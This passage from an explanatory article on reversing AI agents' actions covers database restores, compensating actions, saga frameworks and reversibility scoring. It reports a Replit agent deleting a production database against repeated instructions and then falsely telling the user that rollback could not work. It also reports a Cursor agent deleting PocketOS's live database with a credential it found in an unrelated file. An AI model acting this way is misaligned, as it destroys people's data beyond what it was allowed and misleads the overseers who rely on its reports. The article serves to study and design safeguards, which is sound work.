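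Waghmare and Sufi ran each combination on four versions of the file, with different characters and line endings, and got the same results for all four. In all eight tests that included later work, restoring the whole file erased that work. The restored file matched the original exactly each time, so a company that checked the restore by comparing the two would have counted it as a success. In a fourth scenario, the software couldn't save a copy before the agent's edit, and it held back the edit.

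Replacing a whole file predictably removes whatever people have written since. In the tests with Git, the program most developers use to keep versions of code, undo failed in less obvious ways. Git stores work as a chain of saved versions called commits, and a developer can undo the latest one by moving back a step. This worked when the agent's commit was the latest, but when a colleague had made another commit afterwards, it removed the colleague's commit from the chain and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on disk, but anyone who assumed the undo had worked would have kept the wrong commit.

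The undo also failed if the developer had been in the middle of merging two branches when the agent made its commit. Moving back one commit restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress. If the developer then committed again, Git would record an ordinary commit instead of a merge. In another test, the developer had marked one version of a file for the next commit and then edited the file further. The agent removed the mark, and the attempt to restore it marked the newer version instead.

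Waghmare and Sufi found similar problems in SQLite, a small database program. The agent's tool made each change final before reporting back, so the database's command for cancelling unfinished changes could no longer undo it. If the agent had created a table and somebody had since added a row, deleting the table also deleted that row and left the database looking exactly as it had before the agent's action. If the table used automatic numbering, deleting it left an empty internal table behind.

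The most useful SQLite result came from restoring a single value only if the row still contained the agent's value. The researchers saved the old value before the agent's edit and put it back later. This worked when nobody else had changed anything and when somebody had changed a different row. If somebody had since changed the same row, the condition failed and the newer value stayed.

These experiments are small and artificial. The Git and SQLite tests covered six tools in 16 situations, with two sets of text for each, and a complete repeat gave the same results. Nobody edited anything while a restore was in progress, though that could easily happen in a busy shop. The researchers picked situations to test particular claims about recovery, so the results can't show how often restores destroy work in real companies. They do show that a restore tool should pass two tests, one for whether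 the mistake is gone and another for whether later work is still there.

### Putting the customer's address back

The shop can treat the fields of a customer record like paragraphs in a file. Suppose Maria has added the new phone number since the agent's edit:

| Field | Before the agent's edit | Just after | Now | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 12 Mill Lane | 21 Mill Lane | 21 Mill Lane | Put back 12 Mill Lane |
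| Phone | 555 0101 | 555 0101 | 555 0199 | Keep 555 0199 |

The shop should therefore change only the address, and only if it is still 21 Mill Lane. DynamoDB can check this condition and make the change in one step, so nobody can edit the address in between. If the customer has meanwhile moved to 5 Station Road, the condition fails and the new address stays.

The condition allows a wrong reversal in one case. Suppose the customer really does move to 21 Mill Lane, and Maria checks the address and saves it again unchanged. The address still matches the agent's value, so the reversal would replace a correct address with an old one. The shop could prevent this by giving the address its own version number, which goes up each time somebody saves the address. A single version number for the whole record would also block the reversal when somebody had changed only the phone number.

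The shop also needs to find the old address, which DynamoDB's change stream keeps for only 24 hours. After that, the shop can restore the whole table as it was at 9:13 to a new table, look up customer 4711 and copy back the one field. This takes longer, but the live table stays in use. The same method works for the 11,520 wrong edits that a faulty agent could make in 96 minutes. A program could go through them and list those where the condition fails. If 2% of the customers had changed their address since, staff would have about 230 cases to review.

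### Replit's wrong answer

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a database that, according to Jason Lemkin's company SaaStr, held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin hadn't realised that the development version of the app used the same database as the live one. He had told the agent many times not to change anything, including eleven times in capital letters.

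The agent then claimed that Replit's rollback function didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin posted on 19 July that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback reverses database changes, but according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to this documentation. A customer who believed such an answer might start rebuilding the data by hand, or do nothing until the copy expired.

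The guide also warned that the rollback discards everything after the chosen checkpoint, including people's own edits. Replit has since separated development databases from live ones and, by default, restricts the agent to the development databases. Restoring a daily backup of a live database still replaces all of its current data. Replit's *Data recovery* explains that the replaced data isn't deleted, but customers need help from Replit's support staff to get it back.

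Rubrik published its launch post for Agent Rewind 24 days after Lemkin's message. In it, the company cited the deletion as an example of what agents can do and said that nobody had discovered the damage until it was too late. It didn't mention that Replit's own rollback had recovered the data.

### PocketOS and the missing backups

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's test environment. The founder, Crane, described what happened in a post the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent came across a login problem and tried to solve it by deleting a volume at Railway. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the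 token to manage web domains, but it gave full access to Railway's API. The agent deleted the live database with a single request, in nine seconds.

The backups disappeared with the database because Railway stored them in the same volume. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

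Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports Crane's announcement on 27 April that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that PocketOS has all its data again. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" for every customer at another location, and that the agent's request had made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable. He doesn't say which of these copies Railway used. PocketOS had been running on an old copy in the meantime, so somebody presumably had to combine the recovered data with bookings entered since, but he doesn't describe that either.

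PocketOS could not have counted on this outcome. Eleven days earlier, another customer trying to fix a conflict between two volumes had deleted the wrong one with the same type of request. The customer asked for any copy Railway might have in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and didn't mention disaster backups. If Railway keeps these backups for every customer, it may have had a copy of that database too. Crane's post had drawn more than 6.8 million views when 6abc reported on it in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, and this publicity may have led Railway to look harder.

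At the time, Railway's 48-hour wait applied to deletions through its website but not to those through its API, which agents tend to use. Railway extended the wait to the API because of the PocketOS case, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). The company also now delays deleting backups.

### The AWS outage and Kiro

In December 2025 AWS had a 13-hour outage that the Financial Times, citing anonymous Amazon employees, later linked to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to the summary of that report in Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Kiro was working autonomously when it encountered a problem and decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

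Amazon published a reply the day after the report. It blamed user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to analyse their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon called the newspaper's claim of a second outage "entirely false". It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

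Much of this dispute is about blame. An agent can choose a harmful action and also have permissions it should never have had, and Amazon didn't say in its reply whether Kiro deleted anything. Deleting and recreating an environment is a common repair when the settings exist as code, and in a test account it might do no harm. In a live system, customers have to wait until the new environment works. If the figure of 13 hours is right, even a company with AWS's expertise can take much longer to recover than the shop's four-hour limit.

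### What a guaranteed restore requires

The shop can guarantee that it can restore its data only if it has a copy from before the mistake, and that copy covers everything the agent can change, including settings and permissions. The shop should decide how long to keep copies based on how long it takes to notice mistakes. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover that its agent had opened files on the Medicare website. If the shop took that long and had only a seven-day window, like the one on Replit's Core plan, every copy it had would contain the wrong address.

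The agent must also be unable to delete the copy, with its own credentials or any others it can obtain. The PocketOS agent used a token from a file unrelated to its task. A separate account for backups helps if no credential for it is stored anywhere the agent can look. Snowflake, which hosts companies' data, says that no user, role or agent, including the account's administrator, can alter or delete its write-once backups. The shop should protect the encryption keys for its backups in the same way, since an agent that can destroy the keys doesn't need to delete the copies. In ITPro's *Agent 009… the nine-second warning*, Mark Molyneux of Commvault recommends that companies check whether their live and recovery systems share credentials. His firm sells recovery products, but PocketOS's experience supports the advice.

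The backup has to be recent enough to meet the recovery point objective. PocketOS had a backup that the agent couldn't reach, but it was three months old.

Finally, the shop has to rehearse the restore. It can recover its data into a separate account, count the records, compare a sample with the live system and time the process. It should also simulate a disaster. If PocketOS had created a test volume with a backup and then deleted the volume through the API, it would have seen the backup disappear too. A rehearsal would also have shown Lemkin that Replit's rollback covered his database, despite what the agent told him.

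If all these conditions hold, the shop can guarantee that within four hours of noticing the mistake, it will restore its data to a point no more than an hour before the mistake happened. This guarantee holds whether the agent misread a complaint or an attacker took control of it, because none of the conditions depends on how the agent behaves.

The shop can't guarantee that it will keep all the work done since. It could do so only if it had a complete record of the agent's changes, including any made by scripts that left no trace, and if nobody had edited the same fields afterwards. The shop can't control what its customers and staff edit, but it can have the software check the field's version number before each reversal. If the field has a newer entry, the software leaves it alone and passes the case to a person.

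## Reversing an action with a second action

The complaints agent's second step was to order a 200-dollar replacement from a supplier. The order is now in the supplier's system, so the shop cannot remove it by restoring a backup. If the shop restored its own database to 9:13, it would lose its record of the order, including the order number, and the supplier would still send the machine and the bill. The shop has to offset the order with a new action, called a compensating action. Here it can cancel the order, which the supplier allows until dispatch for a 15-dollar fee.

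### Why a transaction can't cover another company

Within one database, software can avoid half-finished work by using a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. Transactions have four properties, abbreviated ACID: atomicity (all or nothing), consistency (the data still obey the database's rules), isolation (unfinished work doesn't affect other users) and durability (finished work survives a crash). Suppose the agent changes the customer's address and the status of her complaint in one transaction. If the status change fails, the database discards the new address too, and nobody else will have seen it.

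Two-phase commit lets several databases share a transaction. A coordinating program first sends each database a request to prepare its change. A database replies yes only after it has saved the change, locked the records involved and guaranteed that it can finish. If every database replies yes, the coordinator instructs them all to finish. Otherwise, it instructs them to discard the change. A database that has replied yes can't finish or discard the change without that instruction, so if the coordinator crashes before sending it, the records stay locked until the coordinator recovers.

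To take part, the supplier would have to let the shop's software lock stock in the supplier's warehouse system. The supplier has little reason to accept this, because a crash at the shop could then stop it from selling that machine to anyone else. The work may also take too long for a transaction. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1999 argument that transactions suit business processes badly because those processes run for a long time. If the agent waits two days for a customer's reply, a lock would block everyone else during that time.

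### Sagas

In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative called a saga. As Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, describe it, a saga divides a long piece of work into steps T₁ to Tₙ. Each step is a transaction within one system and takes effect immediately. Each also has a compensating action, C₁ to Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, its own system discards it, and the software compensates for the completed steps, starting with the latest:

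T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

The sequence matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, if T₁ opens an account with the supplier and T₂ places an order through it, the shop should cancel the order before it closes the account.

A saga exposes its intermediate states, whereas a transaction hides them. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues point out in *Tracking State Footprints* (2027) that a change made through another organisation's API is visible at once, possibly before anyone notices a conflict. While the shop's order is open, the supplier may reserve its last machine and turn away another buyer. Cancelling the order doesn't bring that buyer back. A second agent at the shop might also read that a replacement is on its way and close the complaint.

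To test what happens when agents act on one another's changes, Mraz and colleagues had several agents remove an outdated feature from a code base, working in parallel wherever the plan allowed. This took about 40% less time than doing the tasks one after another, but it caused errors. In their worked example, one agent deletes a field that another agent's code still needs. The plan correctly has the second agent start after the first has finished, but it doesn't mention the field. After a model added the missing dependencies to the plan, the agents succeeded and were still 1.23 times as fast as the sequential run. An undo tool could run into the same problem, because reversing one agent's change can break work that another agent has since built on it.

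### Steps that nobody planned

In a classical saga, developers write down the steps and their compensating actions beforehand. An AI agent chooses its steps as it goes. If it uses each tool at most once, four tools allow 64 different sequences and ten tools allow almost ten million, which is too many for any developer to write a recovery plan for each.

An early design, *GoEX* (2024), let a model's actions run and had the user check them afterwards. It combined undo with limits on the damage an action could do. In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) defined a transaction for agents, in which the agent's work counts as final only if it meets the conditions of the task. Otherwise, the software reverses or compensates for whatever it can. They built this into an agent that analyses data in its own workspace, where software can hold back a change until it has passed a check. The agent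 scored 10.6% better than competing agents on data-analysis benchmarks, but these benchmarks don't test whether it could reverse an action outside the workspace, such as an order placed with a supplier.

Developers can also attach a compensating action to each tool instead of planning for whole sequences of calls. Ten tools then need at most ten compensating actions, however the agent combines them. The software needs a log of the agent's calls to run the right compensating actions in the right order.

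### Robust Agent Compensation

In May 2026, Perera and colleagues at the software company WSO2 and the University of Stuttgart presented such a system, called Robust Agent Compensation (RAC). Developers can add RAC to an existing agent without changing the agent's code. It consists of three procedures.

Before making each tool call, the *interceptor* logs the call and its inputs as "pending". If the call succeeds, the interceptor adds the result to the log and marks the call as completed. If the call fails, it marks the call as failed and starts the recovery procedure. After the recovery, it adds a summary of what was done to the text that the model receives, so the agent can take it into account in its next step.

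The *recovery procedure* uses error codes and a language model to judge whether an error is temporary. If it is, the procedure repeats the call, waiting between attempts. If that doesn't work, it uses a model to find another tool call that could do the same job, such as an order from a different supplier. If that fails too, it rolls back the entire task.

The *rollback procedure* reads the log to reconstruct which calls depended on which, then compensates for each call before the calls it depended on. For each one, it looks up the compensating tool and runs it with inputs taken from the original call and its result. To reverse an order, for example, it would pass the order number from the supplier's reply to a tool that cancels orders.

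Developers can list the pairs of tools. The maker of a tool can also add a label to its MCP description, for instance that "cancel_flight" reverses "book_flight". The label doesn't specify which inputs the compensating tool needs, so a model may still have to work them out. If RAC finds neither a listed pair nor a label, it uses a language model to choose the compensating tool. Perera and colleagues call RAC deterministic, but only its bookkeeping is, because a model may choose both the compensating action and its inputs.

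RAC normally starts when a call fails. All four of the complaints agent's calls succeeded, so there was no error to trigger a rollback. Developers can prompt a model to look for faults in successful results, but the model may repeat the agent's mistake. Retrying is also risky, because if only the supplier's reply got lost, a repeat could place a second order.

### How well RAC worked in tests

Perera and colleagues compared four systems: a standard agent, the same agent with instructions to recover from failures, SagaLLM, and the standard agent with RAC. They ran each problem three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash. SagaLLM's published code failed when they ran it, and its developers didn't reply, so Perera and colleagues repaired it themselves. This makes the comparison with SagaLLM less certain.

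The benchmark τ²-bench (tau-squared-bench) simulates customer service in three industries. The success rates were:

| Industry | Standard agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail | 90% | 91% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecom | 45% | Not reported | 100% | 99% |

An agent can also succeed in this benchmark by handing a task to a person, as long as it leaves no side effects. In telecom, SagaLLM completed only 2% of the tasks itself, while RAC completed 99%. RAC took longer there, 58 seconds a task to SagaLLM's 32, and used more text.

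The researchers selected five planning and scheduling problems from REALM-Bench, and each problem's description mentions everything that may go wrong. The standard agent succeeded in all 15 runs, so the researchers couldn't use these problems to tell whether RAC makes an agent more reliable. RAC processed fewer tokens (short pieces of text) than SagaLLM, with between 9,000 and 33,000 per problem compared with between 52,000 and 250,000. The paper's results for one problem are inconsistent, since one table lists three RAC successes in three runs and another lists one, apparently with the same model.

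The researchers then added three problems with failures that the description doesn't mention. They ran these with Gemini 2.5 Flash and again with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. Each cell gives the successes in three runs with Gemini, then with GPT-5.4:

| Problem | Standard agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
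| Machines break down permanently | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

RAC did best overall, but it succeeded in only two of six runs on the flight problem, the one that resembles the shop's situation. In that problem, the agent has to cancel two bookings that have already succeeded. None of the systems managed this with GPT-5.4. Perera and colleagues attribute the poorer results with the stronger model to hallucinations. By default, RAC relied on a model to find the compensating actions in these tests. Pairs written by hand might well have improved the result, but the paper reports no flight runs that used them.

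### Tools with no known compensating action

If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues explain that many harmless tools, such as one that prints text on the screen, have no opposite, and an error message for each would interrupt normal work. They concede that this is a simplification and suggest that a future version could ask the user instead.

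The assumption is wrong for the complaints agent's third step, the e-mail that promised the customer a replacement and a refund. The shop has no tool for taking back an e-mail, so RAC would skip this step. It could then report a successful rollback even though the customer still expects both. The shop could avoid this by sorting its tools beforehand into those that only read data, those with a tested compensating action, and those that need a person's approval. Any unsorted tool should require approval.

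### SagaLLM and compensating actions written by a model

SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions. Given a task and its constraints, the model lists the steps and their dependencies. For each step, it writes one agent to carry out the step and another to reverse it, and specifies what to log. A checking stage then examines the structure, the constraints and the compensating actions, and the model revises the plan until it passes.

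In Chang and Geng's example, a traveller approves a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The software books the outward flight, the Berlin hotel, the train, the Cologne hotel and the return flight. If a booking fails, the software cancels the earlier ones, subject to each company's cancellation rules, and replans the affected part of the trip.

This could save developers a lot of work, but a model can write a compensating action that looks right without reversing the original action. To reverse the supplier order, it might delete the order from the shop's own records without telling the supplier. The shop would probably discover the mistake only by trying the action on the supplier's system. *Mnemosyne* (Chang, Geng and Chang, 2026), a later paper on checking and repairing such workflows, acknowledges that an action written by a model can be valid in form but out of date, impossible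 to carry out or in conflict with another action.

In a preprint, Chang and Geng test SagaLLM on four problems from REALM-Bench. In one, a family is preparing a Thanksgiving dinner when a relative's flight is delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7, without SagaLLM, produced a new plan that left the oven unattended and moved the dinner past its deadline. In another, a traffic alert arrives while guests are travelling to a wedding. DeepSeek R1 had a driver set off for the airport at 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. Chang and Geng report that SagaLLM avoids such errors by keeping completed actions in a separate log that replanning can't change.

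The preprint gives no success rates for these cases, which test whether a schedule is consistent and did not require any airline or hotel to accept a cancellation. Even so, a summary table lists SagaLLM's consistency in time and space as "guaranteed". In Perera and colleagues' tests, their repaired version solved the three added problems in four of nine runs with Gemini and one of nine with GPT-5.4.

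Perera and colleagues also ran SagaLLM without limits on the problem with permanent breakdowns. It replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before giving up. These used only computing time because the run was a simulation, but at the supplier's fee of $15 each, they would have cost about $510,000.

### STRATUS and its stack of cloud commands

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built STRATUS, a research system that repairs faults in a company's cloud systems and reverses its own repairs if they make things worse. It is designed for systems such as Kubernetes, which is widely used to run software in the cloud. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it, a third tries to repair it, and a separate program undoes failed repairs.

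STRATUS judges a repair by a measure of severity. For a system in state *s*, with |A| alerts, |V| breaches of promised service levels and |L| unhealthy machines, the severity is

μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much each kind of problem counts. A crash of the whole system has infinite severity.

The repair agent can run up to 20 commands in a group. Before each change, STRATUS saves the state of the affected resource on a stack, a list from which it takes the newest entry first. If the severity is no higher after the group than before, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, the undo program reverses them in stack order. For example, if the agent deleted a running copy of a program and then edited a service's settings twice, STRATUS reverses the later edit, then the earlier one, and then brings the copy back.

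Chen and colleagues prove that the severity between groups never rises above its level when STRATUS detected the fault, because each group leaves the system either no worse or exactly as it was before. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. To make exact undo more likely, STRATUS refuses any command that it can't reverse, which is the opposite of RAC's approach. It also turns some destructive commands into reversible ones, for example by moving a file to a backup area instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues admit that exact undo remains difficult when a change involves an application's own data or an outside service.

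The guarantee does not cover a rise in severity during the repair or damage that the severity measure misses. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before it drops to 9. The proof does not count the 18 because no other agent acts on the system during the repair, but customers could notice it. A wrong order from the supplier sets off no alert and makes no machine unhealthy, so it would not raise the severity at all.

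The researchers tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a simulated cloud. To find out how much undo contributed, they also removed parts of the system:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Retries without undoing the last attempt | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Undo, then retry | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

This is good evidence that undo helps an agent repair a system, because retries alone made hardly any difference. The best competing agent solved six of the problems, in about a quarter of the time. On another benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems (50%), compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. But it solved eight ITBench problems by restarting the failing programs, which worked because the simulated faults disappeared after a restart. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may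 not work for real faults, such as wrong settings or broken hardware.

There is little experience with these techniques in live systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research, finds that the evidence on making agent applications reliable, including evidence for rollback, comes mainly from code repositories and test environments. It finds only one study of such applications in production.

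### Cancelling the supplier order

Suppose the shop notices at 10:05 that it didn't owe the customer a replacement. If it keeps a log like RAC's, the entries for the order and its cancellation might look like this:

| Time | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:20 | Place order: one machine, 200 dollars, deliver to 21 Mill Lane | Pending |
| 09:14:21 | Supplier's reply: order 8841, cancellation costs 15 dollars until dispatch | Completed |
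| 10:05:40 | Cancel order 8841 | Pending |
| 10:05:41 | Supplier's reply: order 8841 cancelled, 185 dollars returned | Compensated |

The call to cancel needs only the order number, which the software copies from the supplier's first reply. The shop paid 200 dollars and got 185 back, so the mistake cost it 15 dollars. The supplier keeps a record of both the order and the cancellation. If the agent had placed 40 wrong orders before the shop stopped it, cancelling them all would have cost 600 dollars.

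The cancellation itself can fail, and what the shop should do next depends on the reason:

| What happens | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| The supplier's system is down | Try again, and telephone if dispatch is close |
| The supplier's reply gets lost | Look up the status of order 8841 before trying again |
| The supplier rejects the credentials | Use separate credentials for recovery |
| The supplier has dispatched the machine | Ask the carrier to stop the parcel, or arrange a return |

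If the shop stopped the agent by revoking its credentials, any recovery tool that used the same credentials would lose access too. The recovery tool should therefore have its own identity, with permission to cancel orders but not to place them.

After dispatch, the compensating action is a return instead of a cancellation. A return takes longer, probably costs more, and depends on whoever lives at 21 Mill Lane handing over the parcel. RAC's published procedure stops at the first compensating action that fails and sends the user a report. The agent changed the customer's address before it placed the order, so if RAC ran the rollback, starting with the latest action, it would stop before it reached the address. Whoever received the report would have to correct the address as well as deal with the parcel.

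The shop can guarantee that a wrong order costs it at most 15 dollars only if it discovers the mistake and gets its cancellation request through before dispatch, and the supplier keeps its promise to accept cancellations until then. The shop controls some of these conditions, but not the time of dispatch. It should ask the supplier for a fixed cancellation period in the contract and make a test cancellation before it lets the agent place orders.

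The shop could also hold each order at its own gateway for an hour before passing it on. At 10:05 the wrong order would still have been there, and staff could have deleted it without paying a fee. Correct orders would arrive an hour later, which most customers could accept. Mraz and colleagues propose that outside services offer something similar by letting an agent's software prepare a change and check it before it takes effect. For example, the supplier could reserve a machine for an hour and release it unless the shop confirmed the order. If the shop's systems failed in the meantime, the reservation would expire.

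## Actions whose effects cannot be reversed

The complaints agent's third step was to e-mail the customer, promising a replacement and a refund. Suppose the agent had confused her with another customer of the same name and given that person's address, 21 Mill Lane, as the delivery address. She would then know where a stranger lives. The shop could restore its database and cancel the supplier order, but it could not undo that disclosure.

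### The output commit problem

Researchers ran into this limit long before AI agents existed, when they designed systems that recover from crashes. Such a system regularly saves its state and restarts from the last saved state after a crash. Suppose a bank's computer saves its state at 9:00, instructs a cash machine to pay out 100 dollars at 9:05 and crashes at 9:06. If it restarts from the 9:00 state, its books show no withdrawal, but the customer has the money.

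*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives the cash machine as an example of a device whose effects can't be reversed, along with the printer, which can't take back a character it has printed. It calls this difficulty the output commit problem, citing Strom and Yemini (1985).

The usual solution is to save enough information to recreate the system's current state after a crash, and only then send a message to anything that can't roll back. A patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, describes one way to do this. Computers inside the system can exchange messages immediately because they can all roll back together, but a message to the outside has to wait until everything it depends on is in permanent storage. After the crash, the bank's computer can recreate its state from 9:05, and its books show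 the withdrawal.

This keeps the books accurate but doesn't get the money back. It works because the system never returns to a time before the payout. Brown and Patterson (2003) point out in *Undo for Operators* that recovery systems of this kind don't allow a rollback past the point where information has reached the outside world. But someone who uses an undo tool after an agent's mistake wants such a rollback. As with the supplier order, restoring the shop's database would remove only the shop's record of the e-mail.

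However good its snapshots are, every undo product can change only systems that accept its requests. For anything else it depends on the other party, as a shop depends on its supplier to cancel an order. Devvret Rishi, Rubrik's general manager for AI, told IT Brew that one-way transactions such as bank transfers, and actions outside a customer's "four walls of control", are more difficult to undo. Some actions cannot be undone at all, such as sending an e-mail that somebody has already read.

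### What remains after an undo

Disclosure is the clearest case of an irreversible action, since people can't unlearn what they have read. A shop can sometimes make leaked information worthless, for example by changing a password, but it can't do this with a home address. If the shop's agent has e-mailed someone's address to a customer, the customer may remember it or have forwarded it, even if she deletes the e-mail.

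Recovering a payment depends on who has the money and whether they will return it. If an agent sends a customer 80 dollars, the shop can ask for the money back but cannot take it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), a paper on changing an agent's instructions while it works, classes a settled financial transaction as irreversible.

Physical effects can also outlast an undo. If the replacement arrives at 21 Mill Lane and somebody uses it, the shop may get it back, but the machine will no longer be new. If an agent switched off the cooling in a warehouse, switching it on again wouldn't save food that had already spoiled.

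Lost time is easy to overlook because the restored data may look perfect. PocketOS eventually got its data back, but the car rental firms had already lost a Saturday.

People may also have acted on false information. The customer might throw away her old machine because she expects a new one. A correction can prevent further decisions like this but doesn't bring the old machine back. The shop may decide to send her the replacement after all, which would be fair but wouldn't undo what happened.

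### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi, whose recovery experiments tested how restoring data can erase later work, propose a scale for sorting tool calls before an agent makes them. They also applied it to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers:

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Act | 333 |
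| R1, restorable | Returning to the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would work | Never act alone | 115 |

An action counts as restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the right to write that state back without help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet only the first of these conditions.

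An agent's later actions can make an earlier step harder to reverse. The wrong edit to the customer's address might have met all three conditions at 9:14:02. Eighteen seconds later, the agent sent the new address to the supplier, and the third condition no longer held. The shop can still restore the old address in its own database, but the supplier already has the wrong one.

By the same criteria, the supplier order belongs in R2, because the shop can cancel it for 15 dollars until it is dispatched. The refund probably belongs in R3, because the customer has to cooperate for the shop to recover the money. The e-mail belongs in R4.

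Zhai and colleagues, by contrast, sort actions into four classes and count a sent e-mail as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Each view fits part of this e-mail. The shop can correct the false promise of a refund, but a correction can't undo the disclosure of an accurate address.

An irreversible action can be harmless, such as sending a thank-you note, which is in R4. A compensable action can also do serious damage before anyone compensates for it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore don't intend their classes to replace limits based on severity or permission.

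Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels, produced with AI assistance, place 115 of the 203 tools that have effects (57%) in R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving AI-suggested ratings in batches. His ratings matched the draft for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. The sample included all 31 tools the draft calls restorable, but Sufi put only two tools in that class. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders would notice a change and who could carry out the recovery. A single reviewer who is also an author can't settle which labels are right, but Sufi's ratings suggest that very few tools meet all three conditions for exact restoration.

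The read-only and destructive labels that MCP servers attach to their own tools can't replace this scale. Waghmare and Sufi translated those labels into their own classes for 481 tools, and the results differed from the draft for 118 of them. No combination of MCP labels corresponds to R2, so the labels make a tool that places a cancellable order look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

### How often the agent would have to ask

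Waghmare and Sufi estimated how many approval requests their scale would produce by applying it to 2,158 recorded runs of agents that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some runs came from the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, and others came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads. The researchers counted the calls at which software would have stopped the agent to ask for approval, but nobody actually stopped the agents.

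They tested several rules. The most elaborate, the session guard, asks before any call that could send data outside once the agent has read data, unless every destination is on an approved list. The researchers could link 29 successful attacks to a particular call, and checked whether each rule would have asked before it:

| Rule | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack calls covered, out of 29 |
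|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity calls | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask according to whether a call reads or writes | 1,895 | 18 |
| Session guard | 1,904 | 29 |
| Session guard, with web visits counted as ordinary reading | 1,891 | 18 |

The session guard covered 11 more attacks than the read/write rule, with only nine more requests. It covered all 11 because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. This is reasonable, since an agent can put a customer's data into the web address it requests. But the result may not hold elsewhere, because it depends entirely on that choice and comes from 29 selected runs with one model.

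The number of requests is a problem for all of these rules. The session guard would have triggered a request before about 22% of the calls in harmless runs. At least one request would have interrupted 651 of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent completed its task. The study also can't show how many attacks people would have prevented, because it counted requests without testing how people would answer them.

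### POLAR's reversibility score

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, a paper from October, let software refuse an action when it can't find a way back. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down in advance what could reverse it. Before the agent acts, POLAR looks for a sequence of reversing steps and gives each step a score φ between 0 and 1:

- An exact inverse scores *w*, the author's confidence in the entry.
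- An inverse that works only under a certain condition also scores *w* if the condition holds, and otherwise 0.
- A compensating action scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee.
- An irreversible step or an outside side effect scores 0.

The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

φ(sequence) = min φ(step)

In the main experiment, POLAR blocked any action that scored below 0.80. Suppose the shop is certain that orders can be cancelled, so *w* is 1. The fee is 15 dollars on a 200-dollar order, so the shop sets the loss at 0.075. The order scores 0.925 and passes. A sequence that also includes the e-mail scores 0, no matter how easily the shop could reverse the other actions.

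Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench with six mostly small models, in 150 runs for each model and industry. They compared each model's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without POLAR:

| Industry | Models that improved | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
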